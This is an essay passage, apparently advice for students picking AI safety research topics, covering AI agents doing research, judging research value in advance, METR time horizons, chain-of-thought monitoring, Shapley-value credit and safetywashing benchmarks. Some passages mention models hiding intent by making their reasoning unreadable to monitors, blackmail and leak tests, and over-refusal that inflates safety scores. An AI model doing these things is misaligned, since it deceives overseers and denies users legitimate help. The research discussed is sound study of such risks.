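*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither question came with a benchmark to improve. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was designed for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for running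 experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, and people stepped in mainly to patch one piece of software and extend the deadline. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents' judgement was poor. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after weak tests on small datasets, and neither spent half its budget for the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers, but the agents responded by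 adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model or its software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on more papers. For now, the contrast with Chen and colleagues suggests that agents do well when somebody has already decided what counts as progress, but badly when they have to decide for themselves.

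### The case for conceptual work

A student can respond by working on the questions AI is worst at. Africa expects AI to take over well-specified technical work first, then open-ended technical work within a known field, then formalisation, and finally judging which research directions matter. Formalisation means turning a vague concern into a question precise enough to study, for example by defining deceptive alignment well enough to be confident that a test measures it. In March 2026 he expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at formalisation over the next 18 months without replacing them.

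Carlsmith gives a reason for this order in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). AI developers can automate a task more easily if they can tell whether the AI did it well. People can check experimental evidence and verify formal proofs, but they mostly have to judge conceptual research by thinking about it, and human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten areas of AI research on how much automation could speed them up, and alignment theory comes last with 4.04 out of 10. Dangerous-capability tests score 5.93, and software that helps AI agents use tools scores 7.35. The author spent about a week on these scores and based them partly on ratings by language models, so the order is more useful than the exact scores.

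Conceptual work also has the serial depth that Ord described. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* notes that a thousand agents can run a thousand separate experiments, but can't speed up a theory much if they are all waiting for one missing idea. A company is unlikely to assign its automated researchers to an obscure theory that its leaders don't find promising. If such a theory matters, it may only get developed if humans work on it early.

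The first of two reasons for caution is that AI may suddenly improve at this work too. Africa thought mathematical theory might take 6 to 12 months longer to automate than experimental machine learning, and cited a best score of 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 98% on a corrected version of that tier. Africa's main argument still stands, because solving a stated problem is different from choosing the right one, but a student should be wary of choosing a proof-heavy topic on the assumption that AI is bad at mathematics.

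The second is that Africa expects the rewards to go to *senior* researchers with good judgement. A beginner doesn't get that judgement by choosing a conceptual topic. She might get it from the supervised practice that people recommend doctorates for. If so, *k* would be larger for training in judgement and smaller for training in running experiments. Agents could also shorten the training. If they can test an idea in days instead of months, she will find out sooner which of her guesses were wrong.

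### Problems with answers that can be checked

Someone who wants AI agents to do as much safety research as possible may prefer nearly the opposite kind of topic. If agents can improve any safety score that people trust, creating a trustworthy score for a neglected problem lets all of those agents work on it usefully. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will speed up most capability research tenfold before it does the same for safety, mainly because capability research has clearer measures of success. It recommends making progress measurable on more safety problems, for example by training known flaws into models for others to detect.

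This makes the choice of topic within an area more important. A student looking for a slightly better way to reduce flattery on existing benchmarks now competes with agents that can try 150 methods in two days. Nobody can yet measure some other failures, and a thesis that works out how to measure one would supply what the agents lack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has no target when a failure is new or rare, and that some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

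A bad measure could do more damage than before, because agents would pursue it so quickly. *Desiderata* gives the example of interpretability methods that seemed to explain 40–60% of a model's behaviour, when researchers may have needed 99% or more. Google DeepMind's team took about a year to lose confidence in a similar accuracy score, and thousands of agents could have produced a huge number of impressive papers in that time. Researchers need reasons to believe that a higher score on a test means a safer model, and finding those reasons is conceptual work. The two kinds of topic therefore overlap more than they seem to.

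### Preparing problems to hand over

A researcher can also prepare for AI systems that don't exist yet. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn proposes that people in some fields spend much of their time writing detailed research proposals for future agents to carry out, along with ways to judge the results. He thinks this suits research that splits into many independent experiments. Asking a future AI to "solve alignment" would be a bad plan, because the request is too vague and nobody would know how to check the answer.

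The author of *Desiderata* suggests asking five questions about a problem before preparing it for AI.

- Can people tell real progress from work that only looks good?
- Can many agents work on it at once?
- Does it break into short tasks, which AI will be able to do sooner?
- Would solving it lead quickly to the alignment of superintelligent systems, or is it harder than necessary?
- Will the AI companies, which will control most of the automated researchers, understand why it matters?

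The evidence on whether it helps to write research proposals for AI agents is mixed. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs of their agents with a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference, so when a good benchmark and literature already exist, another list of methods to try probably has little value. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at decisions that a good proposal could make for them, such as which data would give a fair test and what result would justify giving up an idea. Nobody has yet tested whether proposals that specify those decisions would prevent these failures.

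Preparation may also go out of date quickly. Hobbhahn expects nearly all of it to become redundant once AI systems are as good as top human researchers. He still thinks it is worth doing, because a head start of even a few months would let each generation of AI help make the next one safer. This is a stronger reason to take on a six-month project than to take on a whole thesis.

Some of what he wants people to prepare would keep its value for longer, because abundant AI thinking does little to speed it up. Improving the physical security of hardware can take months or years, and so can changing how an organisation behaves. A student who builds a prototype of the compliance-checking hardware described earlier, or works with a company to test a safety procedure, would be starting work that even very capable AI systems couldn't finish quickly.

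## Whether the value of research can be judged in advance

Every way of choosing a research problem depends on people being able to tell good research from bad before it is done. Critch relies on this ability when he scores an area out of 10, and so does a student who writes proposals for future AI agents to carry out. If nobody had this ability at all, the student would do just as well to pick her topic at random.

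How well people can judge the value of research in advance depends on what they are trying to predict. A method may not work, or it may work but attract no users. Companies may also adopt it and be no safer, perhaps because their own engineers would have caught the same failures. Researchers have measured how well people predict whether a project will work and, more roughly, whether others will use it. There is much less evidence on how well people predict whether that use will lower risk, which is what a student worried about AI most wants to know.

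### Whether a project will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language-model experts which of two research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and most had published on the topic. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked afterwards, was right only 60% of the time.

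With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 34% to 64%, and Wen and colleagues had deliberately picked difficult pairs. But the outcomes were partly predictable, since a language model trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Past results therefore seem to contain clues that experts miss, at least when they have only nine minutes to judge.

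A reader who spends nine minutes on a short summary may miss a lot about a project that could take a year. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert ratings of 43 research plans with ratings of the finished projects. Human experts wrote 19 of the plans and a language model wrote 24. Each of 43 experienced researchers carried out a randomly assigned plan, taking about 100 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below are out of 10.

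| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, as plans | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Human ideas, as finished projects | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, as plans | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI ideas, as finished projects | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Correlation between plan and project, human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between plan and project, AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

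The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. People who reviewed the plans had often assumed the method would work, and they rarely noticed missing comparisons or high running costs. One AI-written plan excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, which a later reviewer counted as a weakness. Changes like this explain only a small part of the drop, since scores still fell when Si and colleagues left out the six affected projects.

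For human ideas, the ratings were little help in predicting which plan would do best, which is what a student choosing between plans needs to know. This was true even though the average scores hardly changed between plans and projects, except for the overall rating. The correlation between the plans' and projects' overall ratings was 0.16, where 1 would mean that the plans' scores perfectly predicted the projects' scores and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With 19 projects, the true figure could be nearly 0.6, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. So expert judgement was a poor guide to these projects, but Si and colleagues haven't shown that it is useless.

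Prediction is easier when a project makes a small change to a system that already has a score. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used 288 AI-generated ideas for changing models on eight standard tasks, half of them intended to make the score worse. Five AI models predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea with the highest predicted score from a batch would achieve 70% (√0.49) of the gain over the average idea that picking the actual best would.

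Its R² ranged from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. All five models also underestimated the size of large changes, which makes unusually good ideas harder to spot. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help people decide which experiments to run first but can't replace the experiments. The predictions are likely to help less when a project, such as a student's thesis, has no score to predict yet.

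### Whether other people will use it

Most studies of whether people can predict whether research will be used rely on peer review and citations. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper relevant enough to mention, which is a modest kind of use, but not that a company used the method.

Reviewers would have to agree fairly well with one another to be good predictors. The organisers of NeurIPS tested this in 2021 by sending 882 papers to two separate committees without telling either one (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted the same share at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee chose 29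 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

Even when reviewers agree, they may be wrong about which papers people will use. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) counted the citations that papers from a similar experiment in 2014 had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did (correlation 0.25), perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and papers easier to use.

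Grant reviewers are in a position closer to the student's, because they judge research that nobody has done yet. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises a study of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which NIH usually has to decide. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that later ranked in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded.

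The two results are compatible. Reviewers can tell a sound proposal from a bad one more easily than they can rank sound proposals, and a study that includes only sound proposals leaves out the easier comparisons. Studies of funded grants also can't show what the rejected projects would have produced.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by using 10,625 papers that ICLR, another AI conference, had rejected but whose reviews were public. Wang compared ways of choosing a few extra papers to accept. When the extra places equalled 10% of the papers already accepted, the papers with the highest average scores had a mean citation rank 6.6 percentile points higher than papers chosen by lottery. When the extra places equalled only 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did was no better than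 a lottery. These figures cover the 70% of rejected papers whose later citations Wang could find. They also measure average citations, so a reviewer who likes a paper much more than the others do might still be good at spotting a rare breakthrough.

Authors have some information about their papers' prospects that reviewers lack. In *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2026) asked people with several submissions to one conference to rank their papers before seeing any reviews. Over the following 16 months, the top-ranked papers received twice as many citations as the bottom-ranked ones. But when Su and colleagues used the rankings to predict which papers would be in the most-cited quarter, the predictions were right about 32% of the time, compared with 31% for review scores and roughly 25% for guessing. Authors are much worse at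 judging a paper's absolute chances. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, though only about 26% were accepted.

So a student should trust her ranking of her own projects more than her predictions of whether each will succeed. But Su and colleagues tested such rankings only after the papers were finished. When she has only a proposal, she might learn more from her collaborators' past work. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* reports that, across 13,303 grant applications, reviewers' scores barely predicted later publications, while applicants' publication records were the best predictor. That could be partly because successful researchers attract money and staff, but she still has reason to consider a supervisor's record as well as the topic.

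### METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

We can't count reductions in AI risk the way Cortes and Lawrence counted citations, but we can compare how researchers hoped their work would be used with how people used it, and check whether it led to a decision that made an AI system safer.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, wanted to measure AI ability on a scale people could understand. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted that many AI developers had committed to basing their safeguards on measurements of what their models could do. They thought reliable measurements and forecasts of those abilities were a foundation for responsible governance.

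They timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, from picking out a file to speeding up a trading program, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted the curve

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's *time horizon*. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

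Others quickly adopted the measure. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. The forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead use a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Outside safety, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend line to study when businesses might build their own software instead of buying it.

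Statisticians and other researchers have also tested METR's time horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clear trend as a sign that METR was measuring something real, but notes that a computer could score every task, which favours the kind of work AI learns best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fitted new models to METR's data and found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard AI finds it, despite an irregularity for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had themselves warned that models do worse on messier tasks. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so a model's horizon depends on whom it is compared with.

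METR's research therefore worked and many people use it, but that doesn't establish that it has lowered risk. Strong evidence would be a developer that set a horizon as a threshold and added a safeguard or delayed a release because a model crossed it. The uses above only show people forming expectations about AI, which could lead a government to prepare sooner or an investor to put more money into AI companies. The measure may also not stay useful for long in its present form, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by May 2026.

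METR's work still has clear instrumental relevance. Anyone deciding whether to begin a four-year doctorate can use the trend, even if it hasn't changed any company's behaviour. But we can't infer from its usefulness as evidence how much danger it has prevented.

### Keeping models' written reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described this as a new but fragile opportunity, because changes to how companies train or design their models could make the reasoning unreadable or move it into a form without words. The paper asked developers to consider this risk when making such changes.

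Few safety papers begin with as much support as this one, whose 41 authors included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Hendrycks, Nanda, Shah, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn were among them, although they give quite different advice about which problems to work on. The paper also led to further research. Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed low-resource ways to track whether a reader can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer.

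The follow-up also identifies a gap in the plan. Developers can't preserve the readability of a model's reasoning unless they can tell when it has declined, and efficient measurement was still an open problem. The proposed measures are proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too. The follow-up does cite a reason for optimism. On sufficiently difficult tasks, models have to use their written reasoning to get the answer, which makes it harder to leave out the important parts.

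A reduction in risk would be hard to observe here for another reason. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to refrain from certain changes, so if the paper succeeds, much of its effect will be designs that companies considered and rejected. Outsiders rarely hear about such decisions, whereas anyone could quote the number METR published. An employee's signature doesn't show that the employer rejected anything. Better evidence would be a company's explanation that it gave up a cheaper or faster design to keep the reasoning readable, together with cases where a monitor caught something dangerous that other checks had missed.

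The value of research is sometimes hard to judge even in hindsight. Years after developers adopted RLHF, Christiano and a critic still disagreed severalfold about how much it had sped up AI. If informed people can't agree about the effect of finished research, predictions about a thesis that a student hasn't started are unlikely to be precise.

### What this means for each way of choosing

The evidence suggests using scores for research areas to eliminate poor options and ignoring small differences among the rest. A score of 8 rather than 7 isn't enough reason for a student to prefer one area to another, especially if only one person chose the numbers. Wang's results suggest averaging several people's scores, but people who share a view of how AI could go wrong may make the same mistakes, which averaging won't remove.

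The Google DeepMind team tests projects early, so it has less need to predict whether they will work. This is a strong argument for its method, given how poorly experts predicted results in Wen and colleagues' study. A proxy task can't show whether anyone will adopt the result or whether adoption will help, so the researcher still has to argue for her North Star. The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows that an early test helps only if it measures something useful.

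The difficulty of predicting which research will be valuable supports Ngo's complaint that researchers can't be expected to name the theory of change for a breakthrough, as does Stanley and Lehman's argument about ambitious goals. Wang also cites a review of 105 studies which found that the clearest effect of grant review was a bias against innovative work, so a researcher with an unusual theoretical idea has some reason to persist after a rejection. But if reviewers can't tell which deep questions will prove valuable, that researcher probably can't be very sure about their own.

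Hendrycks's and Dai's approaches both require predicting harm as well as benefit. Hendrycks's approach handles uncertainty better, since a researcher can measure today whether her method improves a model's general abilities. Dai's argument depends on how company leaders will react to a problem being solved years from now, which is much harder to check. He may still be right, but this uncertainty makes it risky to abandon useful work because of a small predicted effect on release dates.

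Advice to build skills first depends least on predicting a project's results, because a student keeps the training even if the project fails. But it still depends on predicting whether the student will learn the skills and later use them on safety.

### Cheap tests and a spread of bets

A quick trial is worth more when it is hard to predict which ideas will succeed. Suppose one in five of a student's ideas would succeed, and a full project takes 26 weeks. If she picks ideas at random, she needs five projects on average to get one success, which takes 130 weeks. Now suppose a two-week trial gives a good result for 80% of the ideas that would succeed and 30% of those that wouldn't. Out of 100 ideas, 16 good ones and 24 bad ones pass, so 40% of the ideas that pass will succeed. She runs an average of 2.5 trials for each idea that passes, which adds five weeks to each project. One success then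 takes about 78 weeks on average, or 2.5 projects of 31 weeks each.

The trial can save her a year without being very accurate, but it must take much less work than the project. This is often possible for an experiment on a small model but rarely for a new theory. A theorist can still start with the step most likely to fail, or show a short argument to someone likely to find any flaw in it.

A field or a funder can support many research topics at once, whereas a student who spread her effort over many thesis topics would learn too little about any of them. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. AI safety funders could do something similar with proposals whose merits they can't tell apart, or support several people who disagree about what matters. Cortes and Lawrence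 give a reason to value this disagreement. If committees are going to make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, so that the same kind of work isn't rejected every time.

Some topics are still better than others. Reviewers can identify weak work to some extent, and the average score of several reviewers beat a lottery even among papers that a conference had rejected. The stakes also differ between topics. Suppose a student thinks two projects are equally likely to succeed, but one would do ten times as much good as the other if both did. Even if she has overestimated that project's chance of success by a factor of three, she would still be right to choose it. She has to base the figure of ten on an argument about how AI could cause harm and who would use her results to prevent it. She can't test that argument in two weeks, but she can write it down and ask people who disagree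 with her to find its weakest step.

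## How credit for impact is counted, and by whose standard

Suppose a student's project succeeds and an AI company uses the result. She and her funder will want to know how much good she did. Even if they knew how much safer the company's systems became, they would still have to work out her share, because her supervisor, her co-authors and the company's engineers contributed too. People also disagree about what should count as good.

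### When the shares don't add up

Counterfactual impact works well for one person acting alone, but it can give odd totals for two. Suppose two researchers produce a result worth 10 units. If the result requires both of them, removing either one loses all 10 units, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10 and the total is 20. If either could have produced it alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has an impact of 0. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives calculus as a real example of the second case, since Newton and Leibniz both invented it and each therefore has a counterfactual impact of 0.

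Sempere prefers the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A person's Shapley value is the value they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. If the result requires both researchers, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 10. If either researcher alone is enough, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0. Each researcher is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 5 in both cases.

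For *n* people, the Shapley value of person *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. *S* has *s* people, and *v*(*S*) is what the group would achieve on its own. The first bracket is the share of arrival orders in which exactly those people come before *i*.

This is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, a person's share of two steps together is the sum of her shares of each step, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. (Sempere suggests that the last property follows from the others. It doesn't, because dividing the total equally among everyone satisfies the first three and still rewards people who did nothing.)

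Sempere thinks maximising counterfactual impact also leads people to choose badly. Suppose 20 people can either work on a joint project worth 100, which needs all of them, or do separate projects worth 10 each, for a total of 200. If one of them expects the other 19 to join, her counterfactual impact is 100 if she joins and 10 if she works alone, so she joins. Her Shapley value in the joint project is 5, so if everyone maximised Shapley value instead, they would choose the separate projects.

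The Shapley value can also be used to assign blame. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release causes the entire loss of 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is 0, because the other nine would have caused the same loss. The Shapley value assigns each of them a loss of 1 million. Researchers whose safety work also advances AI capabilities sometimes defend it by saying that someone else would have published it anyway. This defence looks weaker if they share the blame with that person.

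### Credit and decisions

The main reply to Sempere is that a single person's decision still depends on the counterfactual. Suppose 19 of the 20 people have irrevocably committed to the joint project. If the last one joins, the world gains 100, and if she works alone, it gains 10. If she turns the project down because her share would be only 5, the world is 90 worse off.

Maximising Shapley values can also lead to duplicated work. Suppose one researcher is enough to produce a result worth 30, and extra people add nothing. Three researchers can each either work on it or do a separate project worth 8. If all three work on it, each gets a share of 10, which is more than 8, so all three choose it and the total is 30. If two of them had asked what difference they would make, they would have left the result to the third and done their separate projects, for a total of 46. This example contradicts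 Sempere's more general claim, for which he offers an informal proof, that people who maximise their Shapley values will together do the most good.

Defenders of the Shapley value answer that fixed commitments should be treated as background. The last of the 20 people is then the only one still deciding, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 100. They add that few commitments are really fixed. A funder that always waits for others to pay first may seem responsible for the whole result this year, but the others will notice and may hold back next year.

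This answer defends the Shapley value by making it agree with the counterfactual wherever other people's choices are settled. Where they aren't settled, people who can talk to each other can compare the totals of 100 and 200 directly, so they don't need Shapley values. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards. If a doctoral programme, MATS and Anthropic's fellowship each claim all of one researcher's later work in their alumni figures, a funder that adds up the claims will count that work three times.

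Even then, the answer depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In Sempere's example, a government vaccinates 30% of a state's 10 million people, and a charity's reminders persuade another 500,000. If the government is one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, although it did the same thing. A student whose method a company adopts has the same problem if it isn't clear whether the company is one contributor or ten. The calculation also requires guessing what every possible subgroup would have achieved, and each extra contributor doubles the number of subgroups.

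### Replaceability and arriving sooner

Someone is *replaceable* to the extent that another person would have done the same work in her absence. Sempere considers a job worth 100 units, with several equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. Whoever gets the job has a counterfactual impact of 0, because the next applicant would have done it just as well. With three applicants, the Shapley value is 75 for the organisation and about 8.3 for each applicant, including the two who don't get the job. Real applicants differ in ability and have other options, so a student considering a job should ask how much better she would be than the next person, and what each of them would do otherwise.

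Research usually makes a result arrive sooner rather than determining whether it arrives at all, as Christiano argued in defending RLHF. To value her work, a student needs to estimate how much sooner the result arrived and what it was worth to have it during that time. Suppose she develops a monitoring method that prevents one serious accident a year. She prevented two accidents if the next group would have found the method two years later, but only about 0.06 of an accident if they were three weeks behind her.

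The benefit may not build up steadily. A method for controlling very capable systems could be nearly worthless until such systems exist and then suddenly matter a great deal. Having the method two years earlier then helps only if the need arises during those two years. If a researcher puts the chance of that at 10% for each year, she has about a 20% chance of having made the difference. Finishing one step sooner may also achieve nothing if the next step requires something else that isn't ready, such as a theorem or a new kind of chip.

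These considerations favour problems that few other people are close to solving. But some research does more than make a result arrive sooner. A field may keep using whichever benchmark or definition it adopted first, so a student who publishes one three weeks before anyone else could influence what hundreds of people measure for years.

### Citations, adoption and funders' judgements

Nobody can observe the world in which a researcher did something else, so people usually rely on measures that are easier to obtain.

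Citations are the easiest form of credit to count, but some come from critics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies co-authorship instead, partly because citations are a noisy sign of how other researchers received a piece of work. Citations also don't measure how much sooner a result arrived because of a paper. The winner of a close race may get most of the citations after bringing the result forward by only three weeks.

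A citation also doesn't show that anyone checked the result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. One person coded the papers in this pilot, and the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. A new paper also usually can't cite a replication published after it, so the pilot probably understates how often other people check these claims.

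Adoption by AI developers is closer to the impact a safety researcher wants, but developers adopt methods for their own reasons, as the different uptake of RLHF and adversarial training suggests. A count of adopted methods also leaves out research that persuades a company not to do something, or that a regulator uses and companies dislike.

Funders can weigh evidence that counts leave out, such as a conversation with a company's engineer about why a paper changed a design. But they also read applications written to impress them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and that people tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. The paper doesn't measure how often either happens. Funders also have a reason to judge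 their own past grants kindly.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark seems more objective, since anyone can rerun it. Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. They wanted to find out which safety benchmarks make this easy.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

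| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous situations (BBQ) | −0.37 |
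| Not repeating a user's opinions back to them | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Higher scores mean safer models, so a negative correlation between score and general capability means more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. They advised researchers to report this correlation for any new benchmark.

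A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for some purposes. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it combines the two. This makes it a poor way to compare the calibration of different models, but it may work well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. Correlations across models can also be misleading, because the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety.

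Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, a claim that goes beyond their evidence. They showed that popular preference tests fail to separate alignment from capability. A theorist worried about hidden goals could agree that these tests are bad and still think the problem is real.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but three studies from 2026 looked at related questions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that couldn't distinguish the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The broad findings were similar for models released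 before and after October 2024.

Their clearest example is the accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that the score was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, so developers have widely adopted a measure of bias that may not track bias.

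Results for AI agents are less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. A combined score for general knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34. Conclusions drawn from a handful of models are risky, since two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but only 0.02 among 18.

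Wang and colleagues found a more basic fault in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. The headline score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 out of 1. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although those five can at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

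Safety also seems to involve several qualities that a single score couldn't capture. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and finds that three separate factors explain the results much better than one. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. A researcher could therefore make a model look safer on tests of harmful requests by making it refuse nearly everything.

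A student who reports a better safety score should also report the effect on the model's general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise, and on its answers to harmless requests. She should check whether a trivial rule, such as always answering "unsafe", scores as well. Even these checks wouldn't show that fewer people will come to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends using established methods from risk management and measurement theory to connect what a benchmark tests with what happens in the world.

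### The dispute over the standard

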